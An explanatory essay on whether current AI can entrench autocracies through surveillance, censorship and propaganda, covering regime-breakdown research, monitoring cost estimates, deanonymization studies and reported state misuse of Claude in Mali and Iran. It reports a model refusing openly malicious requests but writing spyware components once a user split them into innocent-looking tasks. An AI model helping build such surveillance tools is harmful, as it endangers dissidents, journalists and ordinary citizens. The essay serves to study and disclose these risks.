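# Authoritarian entrenchment with present-day AI: surveillance, censorship and propaganda

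## What would it mean for AI to entrench an autocracy?

Authoritarian entrenchment is a lasting fall in the chance that an undemocratic regime loses power. Rulers have long pursued it with secret police, informers, press censors and state broadcasters, and some now also use artificial intelligence (AI). A language model is an AI system trained on text that can read, classify, translate, summarise and write; newer versions also handle images, speech and software. Censors and security services have obvious uses for each of these abilities. Could such tools keep a dictatorship in power longer than it would otherwise last, help someone set one up, or produce a regime that nobody could ever remove? The answer matters to most people alive. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of humanity, or about six billion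 people, living in autocracies.

Present-day AI may be enough to entrench an autocracy, though much of the worry about AI and tyranny concerns systems that do not exist yet, such as ones able to run an army or outthink every opponent. Opening letters required many secret police officers, though not brilliant ones, and their number limited how many letters the force could open. If existing models can do that sort of routine work passably, the same number of officers could get through more of it without any further advance in AI.

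Present-day AI here means the models available by December 2026, with their capability frozen at that point but their prices and use free to change. Suppose a ministry can afford to run one message in a thousand through a model. If the price per message falls a thousandfold, the same budget covers every message without any improvement in the model. Officials can also connect a model to more cameras and databases, train more police stations to use it, and sell the finished system abroad.

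An autocracy is a regime in which citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. The term covers juntas, monarchies, one-party states and personal dictatorships, as well as governments that hold elections but make sure they cannot lose them. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced the design and use of six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found that systems in both democracies and autocracies had features that enable authoritarian practices, such as police access to pooled administrative data and human checks that operators ignore. Because the term "autocracy" describes a regime rather than its tools, a surveillance system in a democracy does not entrench an autocracy, though a leader who wants to establish one may be able to use it.

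Entrenchment comes in degrees. A dictatorship that lasts forty years when it would otherwise have lasted twenty is entrenched, and so is one that falls next decade instead of this one. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which the regime is so entrenched that it would last indefinitely.

### How autocracies end

Dictators fall more often than their regimes do. When Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's circle, replaced him and the regime survived. But when protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, the monarchy also fell, and clerics built a new autocracy. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz therefore distinguish the leader from the regime, which they define as the basic formal and informal rules for choosing leaders and policies. In their view, the central rule, which is often unwritten,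 determines which group leaders can come from.

Their data cover 280 autocratic regimes in 110 countries between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45% of leadership changes also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before their ouster, and regimes lasted about twice as long. Roughly 2% of monarchies collapsed in any given year, compared with some 13% of military regimes.

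A ruler can lose power in only a few ways. He can die, or he can be removed by insiders, a crowd or a foreign army. Voters can also remove him, if he holds an election that he is able to lose and then honours the result.

Authoritarian leaders who are forced from office are usually removed by insiders. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik collected every authoritarian leader who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process such as an election or a hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them fell. Members of the inner circle, the government or the security forces removed 205, just over two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16. Svolik concludes that a dictator faces two separate problems: controlling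 the masses, and sharing power with allies who could overthrow him.

The balance between the two has shifted since the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* extends Svolik's data to 2012 and counts all exits, including deaths and elections. Military coups made up almost half of exits in the 1960s and 1970s and under 10% in the last decade of the data, while the share of leaders who fell to revolts rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War ended. The decline in coups explains only part of that rise. A fall in coups from half of all exits to a tenth would, on its own, less than double the other shares, but the share for revolts tripled.

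Rulers who survive their first decades face different dangers. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) found in *After Putin* that death in office was the most common way leaders with at least twenty years in power, excluding monarchs, left office after the Cold War, at 31%, followed by revolt at 24%. Coups removed only 10%. By that stage, a dictator has usually weakened or bought off the people who could have deposed him.

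A dictator's death in office ends his own rule but seldom brings down his regime. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a news account of the research. Coups occurred in 6% of cases in the year of the death, compared with 32% when a leader left office in some other way, they reported on the political science site Good Authority.

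In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data to 2012, democracy followed 45% of the revolts that toppled a leader but only 10% of the successful coups. A tool that stopped revolts but not coups would therefore prevent more transitions to democracy than a simple count of fallen dictators suggests. Autocracies were also lasting longer before language models existed. The typical one lasted 14 years between 1946 and 1989 and about 20 years after the Cold War, according to testimony from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2019). A further increase in the 2020s would not by itself show that AI was responsible, because the older trend may simply have continued.

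### What the ruler cannot know

A dictator learns little from applause because he can command it. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, gives the example of the emperor Nero, who was vain about his lyre playing. Greek cities began sending him every available prize, their delegates begged him to sing after dinner, and Nero decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. The dilemma is that threats make people afraid to criticize the ruler, so the more he threatens them, the less he knows about what they think and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

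The economist Timur Kuran based a theory of revolution on the same habit of concealment. He called it preference falsification, meaning that people publicly state political preferences that differ from their private ones. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran wanted to explain why great revolutions look inevitable afterwards even though almost nobody saw them coming. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, sixteen months before he fled. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would survive, while publicly declaring that the monarchy was finished.

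In Kuran's model each person weighs two things, the rewards and punishments attached to a public stand and the discomfort of living a lie. Let *x* be someone's private preference, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and let *S* be the share of society that he expects to side openly with the opposition, with influential people counting for more. He joins the opposition when

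*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

Here *F* and *f* are the social payoffs of standing with the opposition and with the government, and each grows with the size of that camp. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public stand gets closer to his private view. He ignores his own effect on the outcome because it is so small. So everyone has a tipping point, a level of visible opposition at which he will change sides, and nobody can see where it is until he reaches it.

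A toy case shows how small a change can set off a mass protest. Of ten citizens, one will protest alone, two will join once they see two others in the street, and the remaining seven need to see three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others respectively. The first protests, nobody follows, and the regime looks solid. But if one of the two who needed to see two others becomes slightly angrier and needs to see only one, he joins the first protester. The two of them bring out the third, and each new protester brings out another until all ten are in the street. Neither the ruler nor the citizens could have told the two situations apart beforehand.

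Does repression then defeat itself? Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, worked through the logic and found that it depends on how repressive the regime is. In their model a popular ruler always sees public support. An unpopular one sees it with a probability *q* that rises with repression, because frightened people cheer. If the ruler's chance of being popular was *p* to begin with, then after seeing support it is

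*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, cheering crowds raise that to 87% in a mild regime, where *q* is 0.1, but only to 43% in a harsh one, where *q* is 0.9. The harsh ruler therefore learns little from the crowds, and must choose between calling out the security forces, which is costly and perhaps needless, and doing nothing, which may be fatal.

Mild regimes escape the dilemma when crowds cheer, because the ruler and the opposition both believe the cheering, so the opposition does not challenge him. The harshest regimes escape it because their security forces are already on the payroll and cost little to mobilise, so the ruler mobilises them whether or not there is a threat. Regimes in between are in danger, but only if their rulers were fairly likely to be unpopular in the first place. Such a ruler gambles that the support is real, while the opposition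 gambles that it is not. Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania took that gamble in December 1989, when he addressed a crowd that his own officials had assembled in Bucharest. The crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days. Wintrobe was right about the loss of information, but that doesn't mean a more repressive ruler is always less secure.

### Where surveillance, censorship and propaganda would act

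Each of the three tools affects a different part of Kuran's inequality. Surveillance makes open opposition riskier, so a protester who expects the police to identify him has less to gain from joining, whatever he believes. Censorship lowers *S*, the estimate of how many others would openly oppose the regime, by hiding the evidence that they exist. Propaganda is meant to change *x*, the private belief itself, which Kuran took as given. It also lowers *S* if the state can invent supporters convincingly enough. All three raise the tipping point, and the chain in the toy example breaks sooner.

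A ruler can also use surveillance to learn whether he is safe, which Nero could not find out. Gehlbach and colleagues assume that the ruler and the opposition are equally uninformed, but a working system of mass monitoring would give the ruler an advantage. He could send out troops only when he was in danger, while his opponents would still have to guess. Censorship need not deprive him of this information, because a system that blocks a complaint before anyone reads it can still save a copy for the police.

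People who know that a machine reads their messages will falsify their preferences there too, leaving the ruler with a large amount of insincere praise. Movements, purchases and contacts are harder to fake than opinions, but they are also harder to interpret. How much AI can help solve the information problem depends on what a model can infer about people who are trying to hide what they think.

These tools are less suited to stopping insiders than to controlling the public. A coup needs only a handful of plotters, who do not have to persuade the public beforehand, so censorship and propaganda do little to stop them. Surveillance might, since plotters must communicate and a ruler can watch a few hundred generals and ministers far more closely than a whole nation. But somebody has to run the surveillance, and the head of the security service is himself an insider. The threats from insiders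 and from the public are also connected. As Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point out in their study of long-serving leaders, visible splits in the elite encourage people to protest, and once protests are large, the security forces usually decide the outcome, by refusing to protect the ruler or by removing him. Preventing protests may therefore also prevent some betrayals by insiders.

Elections fall between the two cases. A ruler who allows some competition can lose, and censorship and propaganda directly affect how people vote. Such elections can also help him. Gehlbach and colleagues show that a victory can deter challengers even when they know that fraud sometimes produces it. Domestic surveillance will not stop a foreign army. None of the three tools keeps a dictator alive, though a successor who inherits a working surveillance system starts with an advantage that earlier heirs lacked.

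### Three claims

Warnings about AI and dictatorship tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The first is that AI makes repression cheaper. This depends on what a model can read, how often it is wrong, how much it costs to use, and how many officials it replaces. Technical tests and records of actual deployments can confirm or refute the claim. Sania and colleagues roughly share this view, writing that AI does not originate authoritarian practices but can extend their reach, cut their cost and obscure who is accountable.

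The second claim, that cheaper repression makes regimes last longer, does not follow from the first. A government may keep the savings, its opponents may adapt, or the people being watched may never have threatened the regime. In Svolik's data, uprisings and public pressure to democratise together account for 62 of 303 forced exits by dictators, about a fifth, so a tool that prevented both and changed nothing else would have left the other four-fifths to fall as they did. That share is probably too low for the present, because coups have declined since the Cold War, and it leaves out any coup that would not have happened without public discontent. Anyone making the second claim still has to say which exits AI prevents and show that regimes using it survive when similar regimes fall.

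The third claim is that a regime strengthened in this way could be irreversible. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) begins with the words "All political regimes eventually die." It describes a dataset of more than 1,900 regimes of every kind between 1789 and 2016. The most common ways they ended were coups and changes guided by the incumbents themselves, neither of which begins with a popular uprising. None of those regimes had a language model, so the record cannot rule out lock-in. But anyone claiming that AI could make a regime permanent would have to show that it could prevent coups and change from within as well as uprisings, carry the regime through every succession, and hold off every foreign power, for as long as the regime was to last.

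## Can current models monitor a whole population and pick out opponents?

In *AI and Mass Spying* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguished surveillance, which tracks a person's movements, contacts and purchases, from spying, which captures what the person says. Governments had managed mass surveillance but not mass spying. Phones, bank cards and online services automatically record the data needed for surveillance, but somebody still had to listen to recordings from wiretaps and hidden microphones and make sense of them, so human labour limited how many people a state could spy on. Schneier expected language models to remove that limit, because they are good at summarising conversations and sorting them by topic.

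The US National Security Agency had run into the limit a decade earlier, when it gathered far more data than it could analyse in real time. James Ball (2026), who covered Edward Snowden's leaks for the *Guardian*, recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the agency had spent billions of dollars on mass collection and could show only one result, an intercepted donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball thinks existing language models have removed that limit, so how closely a government watches people now depends on its policies and budget rather than on further inventions.

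### From a message to a file

A state that wants to read everyone's messages first has to obtain them, and language models help least with that. It needs a tap on the network, a phone company that hands over its traffic, or spyware on the handset. But software can now talk people into revealing things. Ball imagines police running hundreds of AI personas that build up a posting history over months and then get invited into protest groups on Signal and Telegram. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) simulated something close to this by giving a friendly chatbot a hidden instruction to steer the conversation towards personal details, and found that the models of 2023 could already do it.

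Next, the state has to transcribe speech and translate the text into a language its analysts read. Older software already did both jobs, but language models do them better.

Language models changed much more about how facts are extracted from messages. Computers could already search for words, and Schneier notes that China's censors could block posts that way. But the method was coarse and easy to evade. A search for "square" and "Sunday" finds messages about picnics as well as protests, and it misses "same place as last time, bring your cousin". A language model can read that sentence together with the ones before it and record who plans to meet whom, where and when, in the same format for every message in the country.

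The state then has to work out which records belong to the same person. Computers could already match two databases if both listed names and dates of birth. Language models can match a forum account to a named person by comparing the account's posts with what the person has written about their job, town and hobbies. Some links don't require a model. Ball points out that anyone who has used an X account even once to log in to a delivery service may have tied that account to a home address.

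The system then scores people by how likely they are to cause trouble and ranks them. Statistical software did this before language models, which mainly add the ability to score people on free text. Finally, the system writes a dossier on each person near the top of the ranking, which analysts used to do by hand. Each dossier summarizes the person's contacts and plans and includes the messages that support the summary.

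A government with such files on everyone can search the whole population at once. Schneier's *AI and Spying*, a longer version of his essay for a law journal, lists some possible searches. The government could look for anyone who is planning to attend a protest. To uncover an organisation, it could look for someone who gives similar instructions to a group of people, and then for everyone they pass those instructions on to. It could also search the recordings it has kept, so a student who first attracts attention in June would already have a file going back to January.

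### The price of reading everything

Developers charge for language models by the token, a unit of text that is on average a little shorter than an English word. The yearly cost of having a model read a population's messages is therefore

people × messages per person per day × 365 × tokens per message × price per token.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, made a similar estimate for video. He assumed 100 million security cameras in the United States, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. That makes about 315 trillion frames a year and costs $31.5 billion, or $315 per camera. He rounds the total to $30 billion. The estimate covers only input tokens. Output tokens usually cost about five times as much, so a 200-token description of every frame would double the cost. However,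 an agency wouldn't need to process every frame, and simple motion detection would discard many of them, such as those showing an empty car park at night.

Text is far cheaper. In a country with 25 million phone lines, each carrying 50 messages a day of 30 tokens each, a model would have to read 13.7 trillion tokens a year. At Patel's price, that would cost about $1.4 million, or five and a half cents per line. If human censors each read a message every five seconds for eight hours a day, the country would need about 217,000 of them on duty every day.

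Patel's price is realistic. In November 2026, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks model prices, listed three small models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Muse Ember, at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page gives the same prices for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The most capable models cost 80 times as much, which would raise the bill for the phone messages to about $110 million.

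A government that those companies refuse to serve could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, beyond the developer's control. It could also rent one from a hosting firm. Doubleword charges 8 to 12 cents per million input tokens for the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, according to its *Models* price list, while DeepSeek charges 22 to 44 cents for its cheaper models, according to its *Models & Pricing* page. Even at 44 cents, reading the phone messages would cost only $6 million a year. The government could also afford to run a model itself. According to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B produces 60 to 100 tokens a second on a single secondhand graphics card that costs about $2,000. At that speed, 300 to 500 cards could write a daily note of 100 tokens on each of the 25 million subscribers. These cards would cost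 $1 million at most, though reading the messages would take further capacity.

Patel also expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold every year, which would cut the camera bill to about $300 million within two years. The lowest list prices have not fallen that way in 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from a family of models released in February, already cost 10 cents per million input tokens, according to Dubach, and the small American models cost the same in November. Ten cents may well buy a better model than it did before, but a state that needs only a fixed level of ability saves money only if somebody sells the older ability for less. Monitoring the phone messages is affordable without any price cut, but only a very rich government could afford to watch every camera.

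Both sums leave out the model's instructions and its output. If an agency submits each subscriber's messages once a day with 300 tokens of instructions and gets back a 100-token note, the $1.4 million becomes $2.1 million. Many current models also reason at length before they answer, and the buyer pays for that text too, which is why Willison warns against comparing models by price per token. Two thousand tokens of reasoning per subscriber per day would add $9 million. Ten minutes of phone calls a day would add about 2,000 tokens per subscriber, compared with 1,500 for the 50 messages, and the agency would have to pay for transcription first.

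These extras change the total but not the conclusion. The cost of getting access to the messages could change the conclusion, because tapping a network, storing the traffic and keeping engineers to run the system can easily cost more than the model. End-to-end encryption also limits access, since only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the messages, and the network operator can see who wrote to whom but not what they wrote. In a country where most people use encrypted apps, $1.4 million would pay for reading only what they still send by ordinary text message.

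### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Messages sent from a registered phone line are linked to a name. People who criticise a government often write under pseudonyms instead, and for a long time most of them were protected because identifying them took so much work. Researchers have directly tested whether this is still true.

The early experiments had models infer people's traits rather than identify them by name. Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and spent about 112 hours labelling eight traits by hand, including age, sex, location, occupation and income. They then asked nine language models to infer the traits from the comments alone. The best models got 85% right on the first guess and 95% within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost and 240 times the speed of the human labellers. One commenter had complained about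 waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 placed them in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

A security service would care more about politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell Republicans from Democrats among 3,511 users of the site Debate.org, who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whom fellow partisans had consistently upvoted. The models were scored with F1, a measure of accuracy on which guessing would get 0.5 here and a perfect score is 1. From one user's comments in a single non-political Reddit forum, GPT-4o scored only 0.61. When the researchers combined its most confident judgments from all of that user's non-political forums, the score rose to 0.80. Comments about politics scored only slightly higher, at 0.83. People who never mention politics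 can therefore still reveal their side through what they say about religion, health, Taylor Swift or Tesla.

A dissident in an autocracy is harder to identify than an American partisan. The experiment had two camps of equal size, and its Reddit users were popular members of partisan forums who had no reason to hide. A current model might do better on the same test than GPT-4o, which is more than two years old, but it still couldn't use clues that frightened writers leave out of their posts.

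To identify an anonymous person, a system has to narrow millions of candidates down to one. The classic demonstration used a purpose-built algorithm to match people to anonymous film ratings that Netflix had released for a competition. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated it with general-purpose models given only plain-language instructions. In each trial, the model received a few of one person's ratings, with some of the scores and all of the dates slightly altered, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous records. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the classic method with its original date tolerance and 60.2% with a looser one. Claude 4.5's rate was 53.3%, though it did about as well as GPT-5 when it had four or more ratings. The researchers also gave an agent, meaning a model that can use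 tools such as web search, 40 search histories from a set that AOL had released in 2006. They chose histories with many local and professional details and removed any in which users revealed their own identity. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of whether AI can identify people from their ordinary online writing. It covered 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. An AI agent was given a summary of what each user had written, with names, links and handles removed. The agent named 226 users (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly declined to guess about the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

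They then built a cheaper system for searching large databases. A model extracts identifying details from each account, a numerical search finds the candidates with the most similar details, and a stronger model compares the leading candidates and decides whether any is the same person. The system also reports its confidence, so its operator can set how sure it must be before it names anyone. The researchers searched some 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. Precision is the share of the system's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of findable people whom it correctly identifies. At 99% precision, the system reached 45.1% recall, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method. Nearly all of the gain came from the stronger model's comparison of candidates, without which recall was 4.4%.

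Being in a larger pool of accounts gives people only modest protection. At 90% precision, the system's recall fell from 68% to 55% as the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to 27% recall at 100 million accounts, though that is about a thousand times larger than the largest pool they tested. Writing less protects people far more. When the researchers tried to match Reddit users across film forums by their opinions of films, recall was 3.1% for users who had discussed only one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had discussed ten or more.

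In the newest test, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used newer models. They wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people, removed the names, and asked 15 model configurations to identify the subjects. The best five succeeded in 47% to 48% of cases, and two of those used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. A developer can set its own service to refuse such requests, but it cannot recall open-weight models that a security agency has already downloaded. Three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the subjects without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

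Many of the names the models proposed were wrong, but those they marked as high confidence were usually right. Across six configurations, between 18% and 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with between 89% and 97% of the high-confidence ones. The remaining errors can be serious for the people wrongly named. When a model had the right person in its search results but chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person about four times in five.

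All of these subjects were easier to find than a careful dissident. Lermen and colleagues used people who had publicly linked their accounts to their own names, and Wen and Li's subjects had introduced themselves in public on Reddit, so neither success rate applies to a whole population. But a government also has more information than the researchers did. It can compare an anonymous account with tax files, school records and phone locations, and it may be able to order the platform to hand over the user's phone number. At $1 to $4 per attempt, it could investigate 10,000 accounts it considers troublesome once each for $10,000 to $40,000. Lermen and colleagues conclude that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator, and that the main change is the cost.

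### One organiser in ten thousand

Deciding whether a writer threatens the regime is harder than identifying him, mostly because so few people do. Suppose a country of 50 million contains 5,000 people who organise opposition. A filter scans everyone's messages, catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 4,500 organisers and about 500,000 other people, so only about one in 112 of those flagged is an organiser.

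If a second reading has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, it cuts the number of innocent people flagged a hundredfold, to about 5,000, and leaves about 4,050 organisers. The odds that any given person is an organiser start at 1 to 9,999, and each independent flag multiplies them by 0.90/0.01, or 90. They become 1 to 111 after one flag and about 4 to 5 after two. A third reading would leave about 3,645 organisers and only 50 innocent people. But each reading also misses a tenth of the remaining organisers, so after three readings the state has missed 1,355 of them.

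That calculation assumes that the two filters make independent errors. Some innocent people would look guilty to any reader, such as a journalist who covers protests, a mother begging her son to stay away from one, or a man who quotes banned slogans to make fun of them. If only a tenth of the first filter's false positives were like this, and the second filter flagged them all again, about 54,500 innocent people would remain flagged instead of 5,000. A second model reading the same messages is therefore a poor check, especially if the two models learned from similar text. Different evidence, such as whether the person's phone was at the last three demonstrations, would be a better check, though it would still wrongly flag the journalist.

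On Lee and colleagues' test, the model had an F1 of 0.80, which means it was wrong about roughly one person in five. A filter with that error rate would flag 10 million innocent people in this imaginary country. Its operator could require more confidence before flagging anyone, but would then miss more organisers.

Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 accounts that had no match in the database and calculated how the system would perform if targets were this rare, with only one account in 10,000 having a match. They report that it would still find at least 9% of the findable people, and that nine in ten of its identifications would be correct. But at such rarity, 90% precision requires no more than about one false identification per million unmatched accounts. A trial with 5,000 unmatched accounts cannot measure an error rate that low, because a system that wrongly identified one in 5,000 would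 quite often make no mistakes in it. At that error rate, false identifications would outnumber correct ones by more than 20 to one.

People can also do the second reading. At ten minutes each, the 504,500 files would take about 84,000 hours to review, a year's work for fewer than 50 officers. A state could easily staff that once. If the filter produced a new list of that size every day, the state would need more than 10,000 officers. The burden of false positives therefore depends heavily on whether the filter keeps flagging the same innocent people, whom the police can clear once, or flags new ones each day.

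Even the most accurate filter will miss some future opponents, because nobody can see Kuran's tipping points beforehand. A model can find someone who is organising a march, but a shopkeeper who will join only after seeing a thousand others march has written nothing that would identify him.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that these errors create an "autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that estimates risk needs a threshold above which the state acts. A low threshold catches more opponents but also punishes more innocent people, who may turn against the regime, while a high one misses real opponents. They say that no update or extra data will remove the dilemma, because credible threats are rare, citizens adapt and officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them.

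Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the result to be "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten controls around a sensitive moment, provoke a backlash, loosen the controls abruptly and repair the damage with propaganda. Their main example is China's zero-covid policy, which local officials enforced rigidly for almost three years and which Beijing largely dropped in December 2022, soon after the White Paper protests. It shows that a government can overreach and retreat, but it is weak evidence about AI that looks for dissidents. The lockdowns confined everyone in an area, whatever they thought of the party. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves mention economic and administrative strain among the reasons for the change. The party also stayed in power, so whiplash can embarrass and harm a government without bringing it down.

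No threshold avoids both errors, but the severity of the trade-off can vary widely. After one reading in the example above, the regime has to act against 111 innocent people for every organiser it catches. After a second, independent reading, that number falls below two. A ruler who would hesitate at the first ratio might readily accept the second. How much a second reading helps depends on how far its errors overlap with those of the first. This favours Anastasopoulos and Lian more than the simple calculation does, because people who resemble organisers in their messages often resemble them in their movements and friendships as well.

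A regime can also reduce the problems that false positives cause it by responding in steps. Instead of arresting half a million people flagged by a filter, it could have a far more capable model read their messages, which at $8 per million tokens would cost about $2.2 million a year. It could then send officers to visit the few thousand who still looked suspicious, and arrest a few hundred. Most of the innocent people the filter flagged would never know about it, so they would not protest.

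Some rulers may even want some mistakes, since citizens who cannot tell what will bring the police may avoid anything that could. But if the police are nearly as likely to come for the loyal as for the disloyal, loyalty offers less protection, and the tipping point in Kuran's model falls. A dictator can therefore tolerate many false positives among the people he watches, but far fewer among those he punishes.

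Citizens also change their behaviour. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention masks, coded language and the move from public posts to private chats. They also describe a "panopticon bluff", which the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"* explains as the regime's interest in having people believe that its system monitors everything. When people discover that it doesn't, they lose some of their fear. But testing the system becomes riskier as it improves, because anyone it catches may go to prison.

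Fear also damages the data. A paper on a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", whose abstract the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in 2023 in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, applies Wintrobe's problem to AI: a system trained on what frightened people write learns less and performs worse. General-purpose language models weaken part of this argument because they learn from text from all over the world. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o generally did better than conventional classifiers trained for the task. A regime no longer needs millions of candid statements from its own citizens to build a usable system, but it still needs each suspect to reveal something, and it learns less from people who have learned to keep to safe topics such as football and the weather.

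Local officials can undermine a monitoring system from within. China's central government judges them on "stability maintenance", the party's term for preventing and suppressing unrest. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this gives officials strong reasons to head off protests and petitions by any means and to manipulate their figures. An official who fears blame for one missed protest will set the threshold for flagging people low, even if the central government would prefer a higher one, and the central government finds out only when people complain. The party has tried to monitor systems' settings as well as their results by requiring large platforms to file details of their recommendation algorithms in a national registry.

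Even a correct list needs people to act on it. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that autocrats still depend on henchmen, who can shirk, disobey or defect. In the imaginary country, about 9,050 names remain on the list after two independent readings. Officers would have to visit each person's address, and more than half of those people would have done nothing.

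## What have states been found doing with AI surveillance?

Security services rarely say how they use language models, so most of the public evidence comes from AI companies that detected this use. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what its customers ask for. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both publish reports on accounts they have banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes surveillance in the most detail. It covers operations in China, Iran and Mali, and one by a commercial vendor, that the company disrupted between January and July 2026. The investigators inferred who was behind each account, and in some cases they state how confident they are.

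Every surveillance case involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, rather than Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* concludes that governments did not need the most powerful models to expand their surveillance significantly. That seems right for the tasks these users set, but stronger models might still have helped them, and price or stricter safeguards may be why they didn't use Fable or Mythos.

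### Building the systems

The largest system in the report, Lakana 360, belongs to Mali's state intelligence service, the ANSE. One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, built it, and Claude did most of the engineering. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice when they switch to another SIM card, flag anyone who uses encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register. An officer can enter any phone number and have a language model write an intelligence dossier on its user.

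Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of some of these records, so an officer has to convince somebody outside the service. The consultant designed the platform to avoid this requirement, and an officer using Lakana 360 only has to enter a phone number. The warrant check in the dossier tool is off by default, and the system keeps the data indefinitely.

Claude helped design the software but did not analyse the intercepted material. The ANSE runs the platform on its own machines with local models, so Anthropic could ban the consultant but could not shut the platform down.

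The ANSE could afford to have a model read every text message on a network of this size, but Anthropic does not describe it doing that. The system collects everything, but its language model writes only about the numbers that officers enter, so somebody in the service must first take an interest in a person, perhaps because the system automatically flagged them. The Mali case is new because one person could do engineering that governments usually hire a specialist firm to do.

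It is not known how many dossiers the ANSE has requested or what happened to the people in them. Anthropic cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, which have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society groups. Those abuses show what the customer is willing to do, but they don't show how much the platform helped.

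Iran's security services used Claude to improve a system they already had. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units, which it ties with high confidence to the country's paramilitary domestic security forces. Both units fed their findings into Arman, a shared case-management system. A person's file in Arman lists their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab for "action".

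One unit, based in the city of Qom, relied on Claude for its software engineering. It built tools that matched phone numbers and messenger accounts to real identities, a fake page that collected national ID numbers, and a Firefox extension disguised as a guide to prayer times. The extension was live, and a member of the unit used it to harvest identities in bulk from the major social networks. The other unit had Claude build a web interface for Arman. The two units shared no code or personnel, but both used Claude to solve the same technical problems with the central system. Bad software may have been giving some Iranians a little protection from their own security services, because their files were hard to fill in and find.

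The user of a separate Iranian account designed parts of a domestic surveillance platform that would combine number-plate cameras with interception of the identifiers that mobile phones transmit. Police could use the two together to link a car to the phones inside it. There is no evidence on whether Iran has put the platform into service.

Claude refused many requests when users stated their purpose openly. It refused when the two Iranian units explicitly asked for profiling and propaganda, but it wrote much of the surveillance software they wanted. Another Iranian user was developing spyware to use against people in Iran, and hid it behind pages that offered tools for evading censorship. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but did worse when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. A model that judges one request at a time will struggle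 to catch this, because a form that looks up a customer by phone number is much the same whether it is for a courier firm or a secret police force.

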